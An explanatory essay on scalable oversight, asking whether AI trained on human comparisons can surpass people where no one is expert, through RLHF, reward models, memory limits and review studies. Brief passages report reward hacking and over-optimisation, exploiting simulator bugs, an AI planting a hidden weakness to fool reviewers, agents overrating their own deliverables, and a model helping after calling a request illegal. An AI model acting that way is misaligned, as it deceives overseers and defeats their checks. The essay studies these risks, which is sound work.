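# Can AI surpass humans at tasks where no human is an expert? Judging good work versus producing it

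## What the question asks

A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do backflips by asking a person, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a plain-language account of the same work, calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". A system trained this way can learn a skill from people who don't have it. AI researchers disagree about whether this still works when nobody has the skill, and about whether it can make a system better than the best people.

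In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give a million lines of very complicated code written by an AI as an example of work that people will be unable to judge reliably. They argue that people could not tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the AI answers questions about it honestly.

The example was hypothetical in 2023, but *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a real product at OpenAI with about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, the company's coding system. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work over five months. They could review the roughly 1,500 changes but were not required to, and they handed almost all the reviewing to other AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). The software was fairly ordinary, and Lopopolo estimates that people could have written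 it in perhaps ten times as long. It is therefore a milder case than the one Burns and colleagues had in mind, though nobody can take in a million lines of code at a glance, as they can a backflip.

Some researchers infer that there is a human ceiling, a limit on how well a system can perform when its whole training signal comes from people. Whether this ceiling exists depends a good deal on what people contribute to training.

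### What people contribute to training

Training repeatedly adjusts a system to do better according to some signal. That signal can come from demonstrations, judgements or measured results, and each requires something different from people.

A demonstration is an example of a person doing the task, which the system learns to imitate. OpenAI began this way with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company hired 40 contractors, and its set of example answers covered about 13,000 prompts. Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task, and nobody can show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a system that follows behaviour specified by people does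 not usually end up far above human level.

Judging work requires less of a person than producing it. The system produces the work and a person says how good it is, often by choosing the better of two pieces. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people were more consistent when comparing. Their contractors, who only had to recognise good performance, read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips.

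Some results can be measured without anyone judging the work, such as whether a game is won, a program passes its tests, or a forecast comes true. People still have to set up the measurement, but they don't have to inspect each new attempt. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that the setup can take a lot of human work, since people may have to define the goals and rules, write the reference answers, and build the environment in which the system acts. Many valuable tasks have no such measure. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call these tasks "fuzzy" and give diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples.

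The choice of signal affects what a system learns, even on the same task. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares two ways of training models to repair faulty programs. Models that imitated human repairs produced small, human-looking changes that did not reliably fix the fault. Training on checked results aimed for correct repairs, whether or not they resembled human ones. Developers can also combine the signals. InstructGPT, for example, learned from both demonstrations and judgements.

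The judge is whoever or whatever scores the work. It may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a second AI model. AI judges are central to how developers use human opinions to train models.

### How a few judgements train a system

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes reinforcement learning as learning "by trial and error". The system tries things, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the system so that it does more of what scored well. A video game provides a score automatically, but a person would have to score a backflip or an essay, and the method needs far more attempts than anyone could judge.

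Developers work around this with a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how a person would score new work. Once it predicts well enough, it does the scoring in place of people. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the 2017 experiments, the person reviewed only about 0.1% of what the system did.

InstructGPT is an example of this sequence. After the demonstrations, contractors ranked the model's own answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on those rankings, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score every answer. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

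In the reinforcement learning stage, no contractor showed the system how to write a better answer. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "what" from the "how". People teach the reward model what to achieve, and the system finds out how to achieve it by trying. This is the reason to think a system could surpass its judges, since it is not limited to methods they know. It can also find methods they would not want. A reward model only predicts human opinion, and a system can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training pursues a judge's approval so far that scores keep rising while real quality stalls or falls.

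### Four ways of not being an expert

"No human is an expert" can describe at least four situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes experts exist but are not available to judge. For example, a typical contractor could not grade a plan for an AI safety experiment. A small number of researchers could, but they have other work, so their time has to be rationed. Ye and Benton studied this problem by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write such plans, with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the scarce expert. When they used the expert's written comments to keep retraining a cheaper judge, they matched the result of training on the expert's scores directly, with a tenth as many expert gradings. Since the expert was itself an AI, the experiment is better evidence about how to use scarce expert judgement efficiently than about how good human judgement is.

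In other fields, experts exist but are weak. Leike and colleagues mention the release of a new gene into an existing ecosystem, which people struggle to evaluate because its effects come late. Ecologists presumably know more about it than anyone else, but their forecasts could still be poor, and they may wait years to find out which forecasts were right. Hiring more ecologists, or using their time more cleverly, would not help much.

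People can do other tasks only slowly or in parts, and the million-line program is one of these. A competent engineer can read any page of it, but would struggle to read all of it and keep in mind how the pages affect one another. Ordinary software companies already face this kind of difficulty. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those who answered, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the numbers deserve some caution. Engineers who build the tools describe the same pressure. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026), who notes that he helps build a coding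 tool, says he used to advise people to review every generated line but now thinks trust has to come from the checks around the code.

Finally, there are tasks that nobody can do. Until November 2026, nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

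The last case was far from the hardest to judge. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that human experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis to make sure it meant what mathematicians mean by it. Programs then checked Alpöge's proof and confirmed that it proved that statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. By contrast, people could have written the code for the OpenAI product but lacked the time to judge it. So knowing that nobody can do a task does not settle whether anyone, or anything, can supply a usable signal for it.

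### What it would mean to surpass people

The word "surpass" is just as vague. The lowest bar is to do better than the people who trained the system. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue met it by playing far better than any of its programmers. A robot that does backflips for a judge who cannot also meets it, in a sense. A higher bar is to do better than the best individual human. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from records of human play, met that bar when it beat the best players. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses both Deep Blue and AlphaGo as evidence that a learner can outdo its teachers, but the two examples support claims of rather different strength.

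The standard that matters most for science or engineering is higher again. It is what a team of good people could do with their computers, reference works and a reasonable amount of time. Lopopolo's claim to have built a product in a tenth of the usual time uses roughly this standard, but it concerns speed and relies on the team's own estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. The Riemann proof is much stronger evidence, because generations of mathematicians had failed with whatever tools they liked. However, a mathematician working with an AI surpassed them, which is not quite the same as an AI doing so alone.

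In games, people can tell whether a system has met one of these standards without understanding its winning moves, because the players compete head to head and the rules determine who wins.

For other tasks, researchers can hide the correct answers from the system and use them only for marking. Christiano and colleagues did this with video games and simulated robots. They trained the system on comparisons alone, then used the real score, which it had never seen, to measure how well it had done. According to Leike, Martic and Legg, the system became superhuman at the driving game Enduro, but the method did not work at all in two other games, Qbert and Breakout. Without the hidden score, the researchers would have had to rely on how the play looked. Burns and colleagues concede that this kind of marking will not be possible in the cases of most interest, because there will be no answer key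 for work that people cannot evaluate.

The remaining method is expert comparison, in which specialists look at human work and machine work, preferably without knowing which is which, and say which is better. This depends on the specialists being good judges, and where experts are weak it may measure little beyond their taste. A related precaution is to use judges who had no part in the training. Ouyang and colleagues did this, and the new contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the original ones had. This makes it less likely that the system had merely learned its original raters' quirks, but it cannot rule out mistakes that both groups share.

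There are four competing views. The first is that a system can surpass people at a task if they can recognise good work. The second is that human limits of memory, time and knowledge restrict what examples and judgements can teach. The third is that the limit lies in the learner, whose design and computing power determine how far it gets beyond its teachers. The fourth is that the limit lies in the supply of tasks whose results can be measured without a human judge. Supporters of these views disagree about whether checking work is easier than doing it, how well people judge work they could not do themselves, and what a system learns from a judge it can fool. They also disagree about how much critiques, debates between AIs or dividing the task can help a judge who has little time.

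## The view that recognising good work is enough

Supporters of this view think a system can surpass people at a task as long as people can tell good work from bad. Christiano and colleagues designed their training method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. They also wanted people without expertise to be able to teach the system, and the method had to require little human time.

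### Turning comparisons into a score

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy (the part of the system that chooses actions) acts in a game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the reward model. In the second, the program shows a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", and the program leaves out the "can't tell" pairs. The third process refits the reward model to the answers collected so far. The updated reward model then scores the policy's next attempts, which supply new clips.

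To do the refitting, the program has to get from a preference to a number. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. Call the totals for two clips $R_A$ and $R_B$. The predicted probability that a person will prefer clip A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, estimates scores from pairwise preferences. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

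Suppose one clip shows a simulated robot hopping forwards and another shows it wobbling on the spot. The reward model gives the hop a total of 2 and the wobble a total of 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, the predicted chance that a person prefers the hop is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Christiano and colleagues then allow for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%.

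After the person answers, the reward model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer, so it is 0.35 if the person chose the hop and 1.23 if they chose the wobble. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of these penalties over all the comparisons. If people keep choosing the hop in pairs like this one, the totals move further apart, and if they keep choosing the wobble, the order reverses. The allowance for carelessness keeps one mistaken click from having too much influence. With totals of 11 and 1, the penalty when someone chooses the worse clip would be 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 with the allowance.

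The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. There is no maximum total. The person only has to say which of two clips is better, not how good either one is or what a perfect one would look like. They can keep doing this as the clips improve, perhaps well past anything they could do themselves.

Human judges do have to keep watching, however. In one set of tests, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program that knew the true score supplied the answers, so they contained no human mistakes. Even so, on the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what good play involves from the early clips, and it received no new comparisons to correct it when the policy's behaviour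 changed.

### Results with robots and video games

In the experiments with a hidden score, Christiano and colleagues compared training on human answers with ordinary reinforcement learning on the real score. They also trained on answers from a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip, which shows how well the method works when the judge makes no mistakes.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the real score. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as those from the error-free program. On a task called Ant, they worked better than the program's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn to move. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the system did slightly better than with the real score.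 Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which gave the policy more guidance. This is quite a strong point in favour of learning from judgements, because it means that training on them can sometimes work better than training on the measured result.

The judges were non-experts only in a limited sense. For the hopping robot, the researchers told them to look first at whether a particular joint moved to the right, and to use its height as a tie-breaker. Contractors who judged video games had to play each game for five minutes beforehand. The contractors were therefore applying a standard that the researchers had set. Setting that standard takes much less skill than controlling the robot, but somebody still had to know what good performance was.

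The backflip is closer to the method's intended use, because it had no ready-made score. The 900 comparisons took a person less than an hour. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300, a car in the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. They had no hidden score to check the results against, so the evidence of success is that the videos look right, which is probably good enough for a backflip.

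The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. The best result was on Enduro. A system that starts by pressing buttons at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores and has little to learn from. The contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing, and the system trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the system improved a lot but never matched one trained on the real score, even when the comparisons were error-free.

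On Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks while avoiding enemies, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. With error-free comparisons, the system eventually came near the level of ordinary training, so the learning method could handle the game and the problem was probably in the human judging. The clips may not have been the only cause, since contractors sometimes disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates. But someone who could recognise good Qbert play from a whole game may not be able to recognise it in a two-second clip.

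The method was cheap, as intended. Christiano and colleagues estimate that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons would take a person about five hours, or $36 in wages at the US minimum.

### Judging outcomes

A year later, Leike and colleagues stated the assumption behind these experiments explicitly. For many tasks people want done, they wrote, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They left "easier" fairly open, so it could mean less labour or fewer insights. If the assumption is true, a person can train a system to do things the person can't do.

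The word "outcomes" matters here because a teacher who judges only outcomes doesn't need to know which moves caused them. Researchers call working that out the credit assignment problem. It can be very hard, because in a long game of Go the mistake may have come a hundred moves before the defeat. A teacher who demonstrates good play or comments on each move has to have solved the problem already. If the teacher only says who won, the learning algorithm works out which moves mattered by trying many of them and seeing how the games end.

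This is why Leike and colleagues expect judgements of outcomes to take a system further than demonstrations can. They mention Move 37, which no human would have recommended but which turned a game in AlphaGo's favour. An expert grading each move might well have marked it down and so taught AlphaGo not to play it, a mistake that an expert grading whole games would have avoided. Leike and colleagues do worry about other surprising behaviour, such as winning by exploiting a bug in a simulator. A judge who looks only at the final score can't distinguish this from brilliance, so they want judgements that reflect what the user intended.

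The distinction between outcomes and behaviour may also explain some of the Atari results. In the robotics tasks, a two-second clip came close to showing an outcome, because the goal was usually to move right and people could see whether the robot was doing so. In Qbert, a clip shows a few jumps whose value depends on what happens later, and contractors had instructions to judge only what they saw. They therefore had to do some of the credit assignment that judging outcomes is supposed to make unnecessary.

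Leike and colleagues grant that their assumption fails for some tasks, including questions with a yes-or-no answer. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry and the system answers "yes", the engineer can only check the answer by doing the calculation, which is the same work as answering the question. The researchers propose asking the system for an explanation as well. The engineer can then check the assumed loads and the arithmetic, which is typically easier than producing them. This only works if the system can explain its answer, but a system might be right for reasons it can't put into words.

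### Everyday examples and their exceptions

After moving from DeepMind to OpenAI, Leike made a broader case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He had worked on the 2017 experiments and admits he had thought it reasonably likely they would fail. He was also impressed by InstructGPT, whose training improved the model, judged by people's preferences, as much as making it more than 100 times larger would have. He wanted AI systems to do research on alignment, the problem of making AI act as its users intend, while people concentrated on evaluating that research. This plan required evaluation to be easier than generation, which he argued is true in most areas of life.

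Leike's most intuitive example is sport. For a game to be worth watching, most of the audience must be able to tell who is ahead and which plays are impressive, yet playing well must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. In chess, a spectator can count each side's remaining pieces, though Leike admits that judging a position well can be difficult. The argument has a selection problem, because people watch the games they can follow. Popular sports were therefore always likely to be easy to judge, and they are weak evidence of how common such tasks are elsewhere.

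Consumer products are a better test because nobody designed them for spectators. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, whether the comparison is of how they feel in the hand or of their memory and pixel count. Leike contrasts phones with nutritional supplements. A supplement may not contain what its label lists, and checking takes expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel. He notes that low-quality products often flood such markets. The contrast supports his claim about phones, but it also shows that quality can suffer when buyers can't judge it.

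Leike also argues from employment. A company can't reasonably spend as much effort assessing an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If assessing work with less effort were impossible, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that didn't bother with them would outcompete those that did. Leike claims only that employers judge better than chance, which is probably true. But managers usually see results come in over months, and many of them have done the job themselves. Neither would be true of someone judging a new kind of work that only an AI can do.

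Research is the case he cares about most. He points out that reviewers of AI conference papers agree a fair amount, and that computer scientists commonly believe many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find (the P versus NP question). He also argues more generally that if good alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI. A researcher who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again alone. The same argument applies to other sciences, which make progress because people can recognise discoveries they would not have made, and there is no obvious reason why the discoverer has to be human.

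Leike lists several exceptions:

- It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature.
- It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.
- Work that someone has designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. An AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by manipulating the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know that this was possible would miss it.
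- Code is harder to judge if nobody may run it. When reviewers fear that a program is malicious, they have to read it first, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

The last two cases are a bigger problem for Leike's plan than the first two. Most useful work doesn't resemble a signature or a cipher. But a system that is much better than its judges will know many things they don't, and if it has any tendency to mislead them, all of its work could belong with the adversarial cases. Leike accepts that the question is open.

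He also discusses an AI that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions. It might design a useful new drug, but nobody could tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, which could still miss side effects that take years to appear. Leike would reject work that comes without adequate evidence. If an AI writes code that depends on an assumption it can't support, people should throw the code away, even though the assumption may be correct. He thinks this loss would be acceptable in alignment research, where safety matters more than efficiency. But rejecting such work weakens the claim that recognition is enough, because people would be turning down some of the work in which the system had surpassed them. For harder tasks, he hopes AI assistants will help people evaluate the work, an approach called recursive reward modelling.

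### Judging freelance work

Researchers still rely on people's ability to recognise good work to measure what AI can do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project came with the client's brief, the necessary files and the finished work of a paid professional. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average, and the median was 11.5 hours.

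Three people compared each AI deliverable with the professional's version and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Asking for an overall judgement worked better, so the index depends on people recognising a quality that the researchers could not capture in a checklist.

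Judging was also quick, taking 11.4 minutes on average, so the professionals had spent about 50 times as long on the work as three judges together spent assessing it. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because almost everything failed. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and many of the failures were obvious, such as files that wouldn't open or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Two judges who each accepted one deliverable in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time.

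In a second, more informative exercise, judges compared the work of two AI agents on the same project and said which was better, with ties allowed. Two judges agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. So when there was a difference, people could usually tell which work was better, but they often disagreed about whether there was one.

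The choice of projects also makes the work easier to judge. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that was hard to inspect on their web platform, such as the server software behind a website. These exclusions were sensible for a benchmark, but they mean that the index samples the tasks for which Leike's principle is most likely to hold.

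By mid-2026, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best result from 2.5% of projects to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up that gave agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. Because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it, a second AI agent also criticised each deliverable until it was satisfied or the budget ran out.

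The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. It tuned the AI judge to match human results on older models, then used it on two newer ones. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted far too much of the new work. For example, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the mismatch, and current AI judges are not good at using such software. People are better at it, but a person who looked only at the picture would probably have made the same mistake.

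Mistakes like this matter more as the work improves. When most deliverables were broken or incomplete, judges could reject them in a few minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement among judges to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time. That should work for freelance projects, where there are professionals to hire as judges and a professional's version to compare with, but neither exists for a task at which no human is an expert.

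## The view that human memory, time and knowledge set the limit

The judges of freelance work could compare two designs side by side and pick one within minutes. Supporters of the second view doubt that judging is as easy when the work is too big to keep in mind or its quality depends on something the judge never learned. Their argument depends on two claims, one about demonstrations and one about judgements.

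A system that learns by imitating people has no examples of work that needs a bigger memory or a longer life than a person has. Programmers write large programs a piece at a time and patch them when the pieces don't fit. A system can learn from many programs made this way, but from none whose author kept every interaction between the parts in mind at once. It also has no example of an argument that would take one person 300 years to think through. Imitation might still make a system faster and more consistent than the people it copies.

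This claim alone doesn't establish a limit, because a system can learn without examples, as the robot did with its backflip. The claim about judgements is meant to establish one for harder tasks. A judge can reward a quality only if they notice it, remember it for long enough and see how it relates to the rest of the work. Suppose two programs look equally good to a judge, but one has a flaw they can't see. The judge will choose the flawed program about half the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 50% preference means that both programs have the same total score, so the reward model learns to give no credit for avoiding the flaw. The backflip didn't have this problem because anyone can see a robot fall over.

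### What people can keep in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work with at one time. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it. They managed about nine binary digits, eight decimal digits or five short words. A word carries much more information than a binary digit, yet the number of items changed fairly little. Miller concluded that the limit is around seven "chunks", or familiar units.

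Learning makes the chunks bigger. A beginner at Morse code hears separate dots and dashes, but an experienced operator hears letters, then words. Miller describes a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who practiced translating groups of binary digits into single numbers. Smith could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row.

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) later argued that seven was a rough figure and that the real limit is three to five chunks. The number also varies with the material, from about eight digits to one or two shaded cubes, according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (2019).

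In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) still put the usual limit at three or four but found that good organisation raises it. They showed people up to 12 items in sets of three, such as three colours followed by three shapes. When pauses separated the sets, people recalled almost three extra items from later sets for each item they lost from the first, as if they had stored each later set as nearly a single chunk. The advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the sets.

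Understanding how several variables interact is a separate difficulty. A drug might work better in older patients, but only in women and only at low doses. Its effect then depends on three other variables, which statisticians call a four-way interaction. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. Accuracy fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. They had the graphs in front of them, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In a news release about the study, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. Someone judging work might do the same without realizing it.

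Judging several qualities together also makes each judgement cruder. In experiments that Miller reviewed, listeners could reliably distinguish about six pitches or about five loudnesses. When they judged both together, they could distinguish only about nine combinations, rather than the 28 or so expected if they had kept the same accuracy for each. Someone who judges an essay's accuracy, clarity and originality in a single verdict may face a similar loss. Miller listed comparison as one of the main ways around the limit, which supports asking people which of two pieces is better.

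These results make it likely that an engineer will miss a problem that can be noticed only by keeping several details in mind at once. They don't imply that an engineer can compare only four parts of a program, because they all come from laboratory tasks, most of which rule out taking notes.

### Mistakes that depend on distant parts

A reviewer might be checking a program of 200 modules, or separate parts. The billing module records prices in cents. The refund module, which the reviewer reaches days later, reads the same numbers as dollars, so a customer who is owed $20 gets $2,000. Each module looks correct by itself, so to catch the mistake the reviewer has to remember a small detail of the billing code that seemed unimportant at the time. Research on children's reading describes the same difficulty. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*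 explains that readers miss an inconsistency if they no longer have the earlier information in mind, and *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* notes that inconsistencies are harder to spot when the conflicting pieces are not next to each other.

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the program. With $n$ modules, the number of pairs is

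$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{200 \times 199}{2} = 19{,}900$$

Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to read a module. Reading all 200 takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If checking a pair for conflicts takes five minutes, checking every pair takes about 1,660 hours, or 41 working weeks. A program with 400 modules takes twice as long to read but has about four times as many pairs, 79,800. Some faults involve three modules, and the original program has about 1.3 million sets of three.

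A sensible reviewer wouldn't check every pair, and good programmers design modules so that most of them can't affect one another. If each module uses five others, there are at most 1,000 direct connections, which would take about 83 hours to check. But the billing and refund modules might share only a database and never use each other directly, so a reviewer who checked only the direct connections would miss the fault.

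### Evidence from texts and code

Readers miss contradictions in texts far shorter than a program. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked 94 psychology students to find contradictions in short texts, telling them that only some texts contained one. The contradictory sentences were always next to each other at the end. In one-paragraph texts, students missed the contradiction while rating their understanding as high in 6% or 15% of cases, depending on its wording. When two introductory paragraphs came first, the figures rose to 23% and 51%. The contradictory sentences were still adjacent, so having more to read was enough to cause the increase.

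In an earlier pilot, Glenberg and colleagues used a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted something the earlier passages implied. Nobody reported noticing, and 95% were confident that they had understood the late passage. The researchers hadn't told these readers to look for contradictions, and around half were unsure of the middle passage, so the pilot is a harsher test than most judging. The confidence is still worrying, because these readers would have given a verdict where a judge who knew they were lost could have answered "can't tell".

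Limited memory may not be the only reason people miss contradictions. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992) reports that many people missed them even in brief paragraphs, and that some later explained them away. It attributes this to readers trusting their overall interpretation too much. More time would help such readers only if it made them doubt that interpretation.

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested how well people detect plot holes in whole stories. They took a fact from the first part of a story and had a language model rewrite the later parts as if the fact were false. Other people checked that this created a real plot hole. Nine undergraduates studying English then read 50 stories, some altered and some not, with three readers for each. They correctly said whether there was a plot hole 76% of the time, in a collection where guessing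 would give 50%. The stories in that collection averaged only 731 words. The readers made mistakes mostly by overlooking details and rarely by reasoning badly about what they had read. Sclar and colleagues attribute the overlooked details to limited working memory.

The number of possible contradictions in a story grows at least with the square of the number of sentences. A story of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs of sentences, and a novel of 5,000 has about 12.5 million. Sclar and colleagues did not measure the students' performance on longer stories, but the performance of the language models of the time fell to near chance when the average length rose to about 2,700 words.

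Code review provides evidence from ordinary work. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 proposed changes to 182 software projects. Each extra file in a change cut a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%. Ten more files would reduce a 50% chance of a comment to about 29%. Attention also depends on file order. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

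The effect on the finished software was smaller. Of the files in first position, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. The rate was lowest for changes of around ten files and higher for very small and very large changes. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a fix. Comments are a rough measure of attention, because reviewers may comment most on the most troublesome files and can read a file carefully without commenting. The study supports the claim that attention declines in large changes, but it doesn't show that review stops working.

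Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave people a task closer to supervising an AI. Seven graduate students in computer science read harmful requests and the reasoning a model had written before answering. For 60 cases, they predicted whether the model's answer would be safe, such as a refusal, or harmful. Some could first study 100 examples with the outcomes marked.

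Students without the examples were right 78% of the time, and those with them 76%. In data of this kind, up to 75% of the answers were harmful, so always predicting "harmful" could have done nearly as well. Chan and colleagues therefore also used the F1 score, which combines how many of the safe answers a person identified with how often their "safe" predictions were right. The students scored 0.57 without the examples and 0.52 with them, where 1 is a perfect score. A simple statistical classifier that used the model's internal activity and learned from the same 100 examples did better than either group.

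One student estimated that studying the examples properly would take at least 12 hours, and another said 20. Chan and colleagues conclude that the mental load makes human oversight of long reasoning nearly impossible. But the written reasoning often didn't match what the model did next. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and then helped anyway. GPT-4.1, which can process all 100 examples at once, also did worse than the classifier. Misleading text probably contributed at least as much to the low scores as the limits of human memory did.

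Time can limit judges even when they agree. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike estimates that a paper for a leading AI conference takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about three hours each on it. Review committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers, so reviewers do detect some real differences between papers in that time. But if a mistake takes 20 hours to find, all four reviewers will probably miss it and still agree with one another.

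### How much information a comparison carries

Judges also tell a system very little with each answer. Information theorists measure this in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and every further bit doubles the number of options. Someone who says which of two answers is better therefore supplies at most one bit. Leike puts the number of comparisons behind InstructGPT at roughly 50,000, which gives

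$$50{,}000 \text{ bits} \div 8 = 6{,}250 \text{ bytes}$$

This is about 6 kilobytes, or enough to store around a thousand words of plain text.

The real amount is smaller, because a predictable answer is less informative. If the reward model correctly gives one option a probability $p$ of being chosen, the person's answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. When the reward model gave the hopping robot a 73% chance of winning, the answer was worth 0.84 bits. At 95% it would have been worth only 0.29.

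Human mistakes reduce the amount of information further. Leike says two contractors agree on 70% to 80% of such comparisons. If one answer really is better and contractors err independently and equally often, 75% agreement means that each contractor is right about 85% of the time and each comparison provides about 0.4 bits about which answer is better. The total would then fall to about 2.5 kilobytes.

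A demonstration, such as an example answer of a hundred words, contains much more information than a single choice. By Miller's reckoning, a word picked at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits. Words in real sentences carry less because they are easier to predict, but the example answer has a hundred of them.

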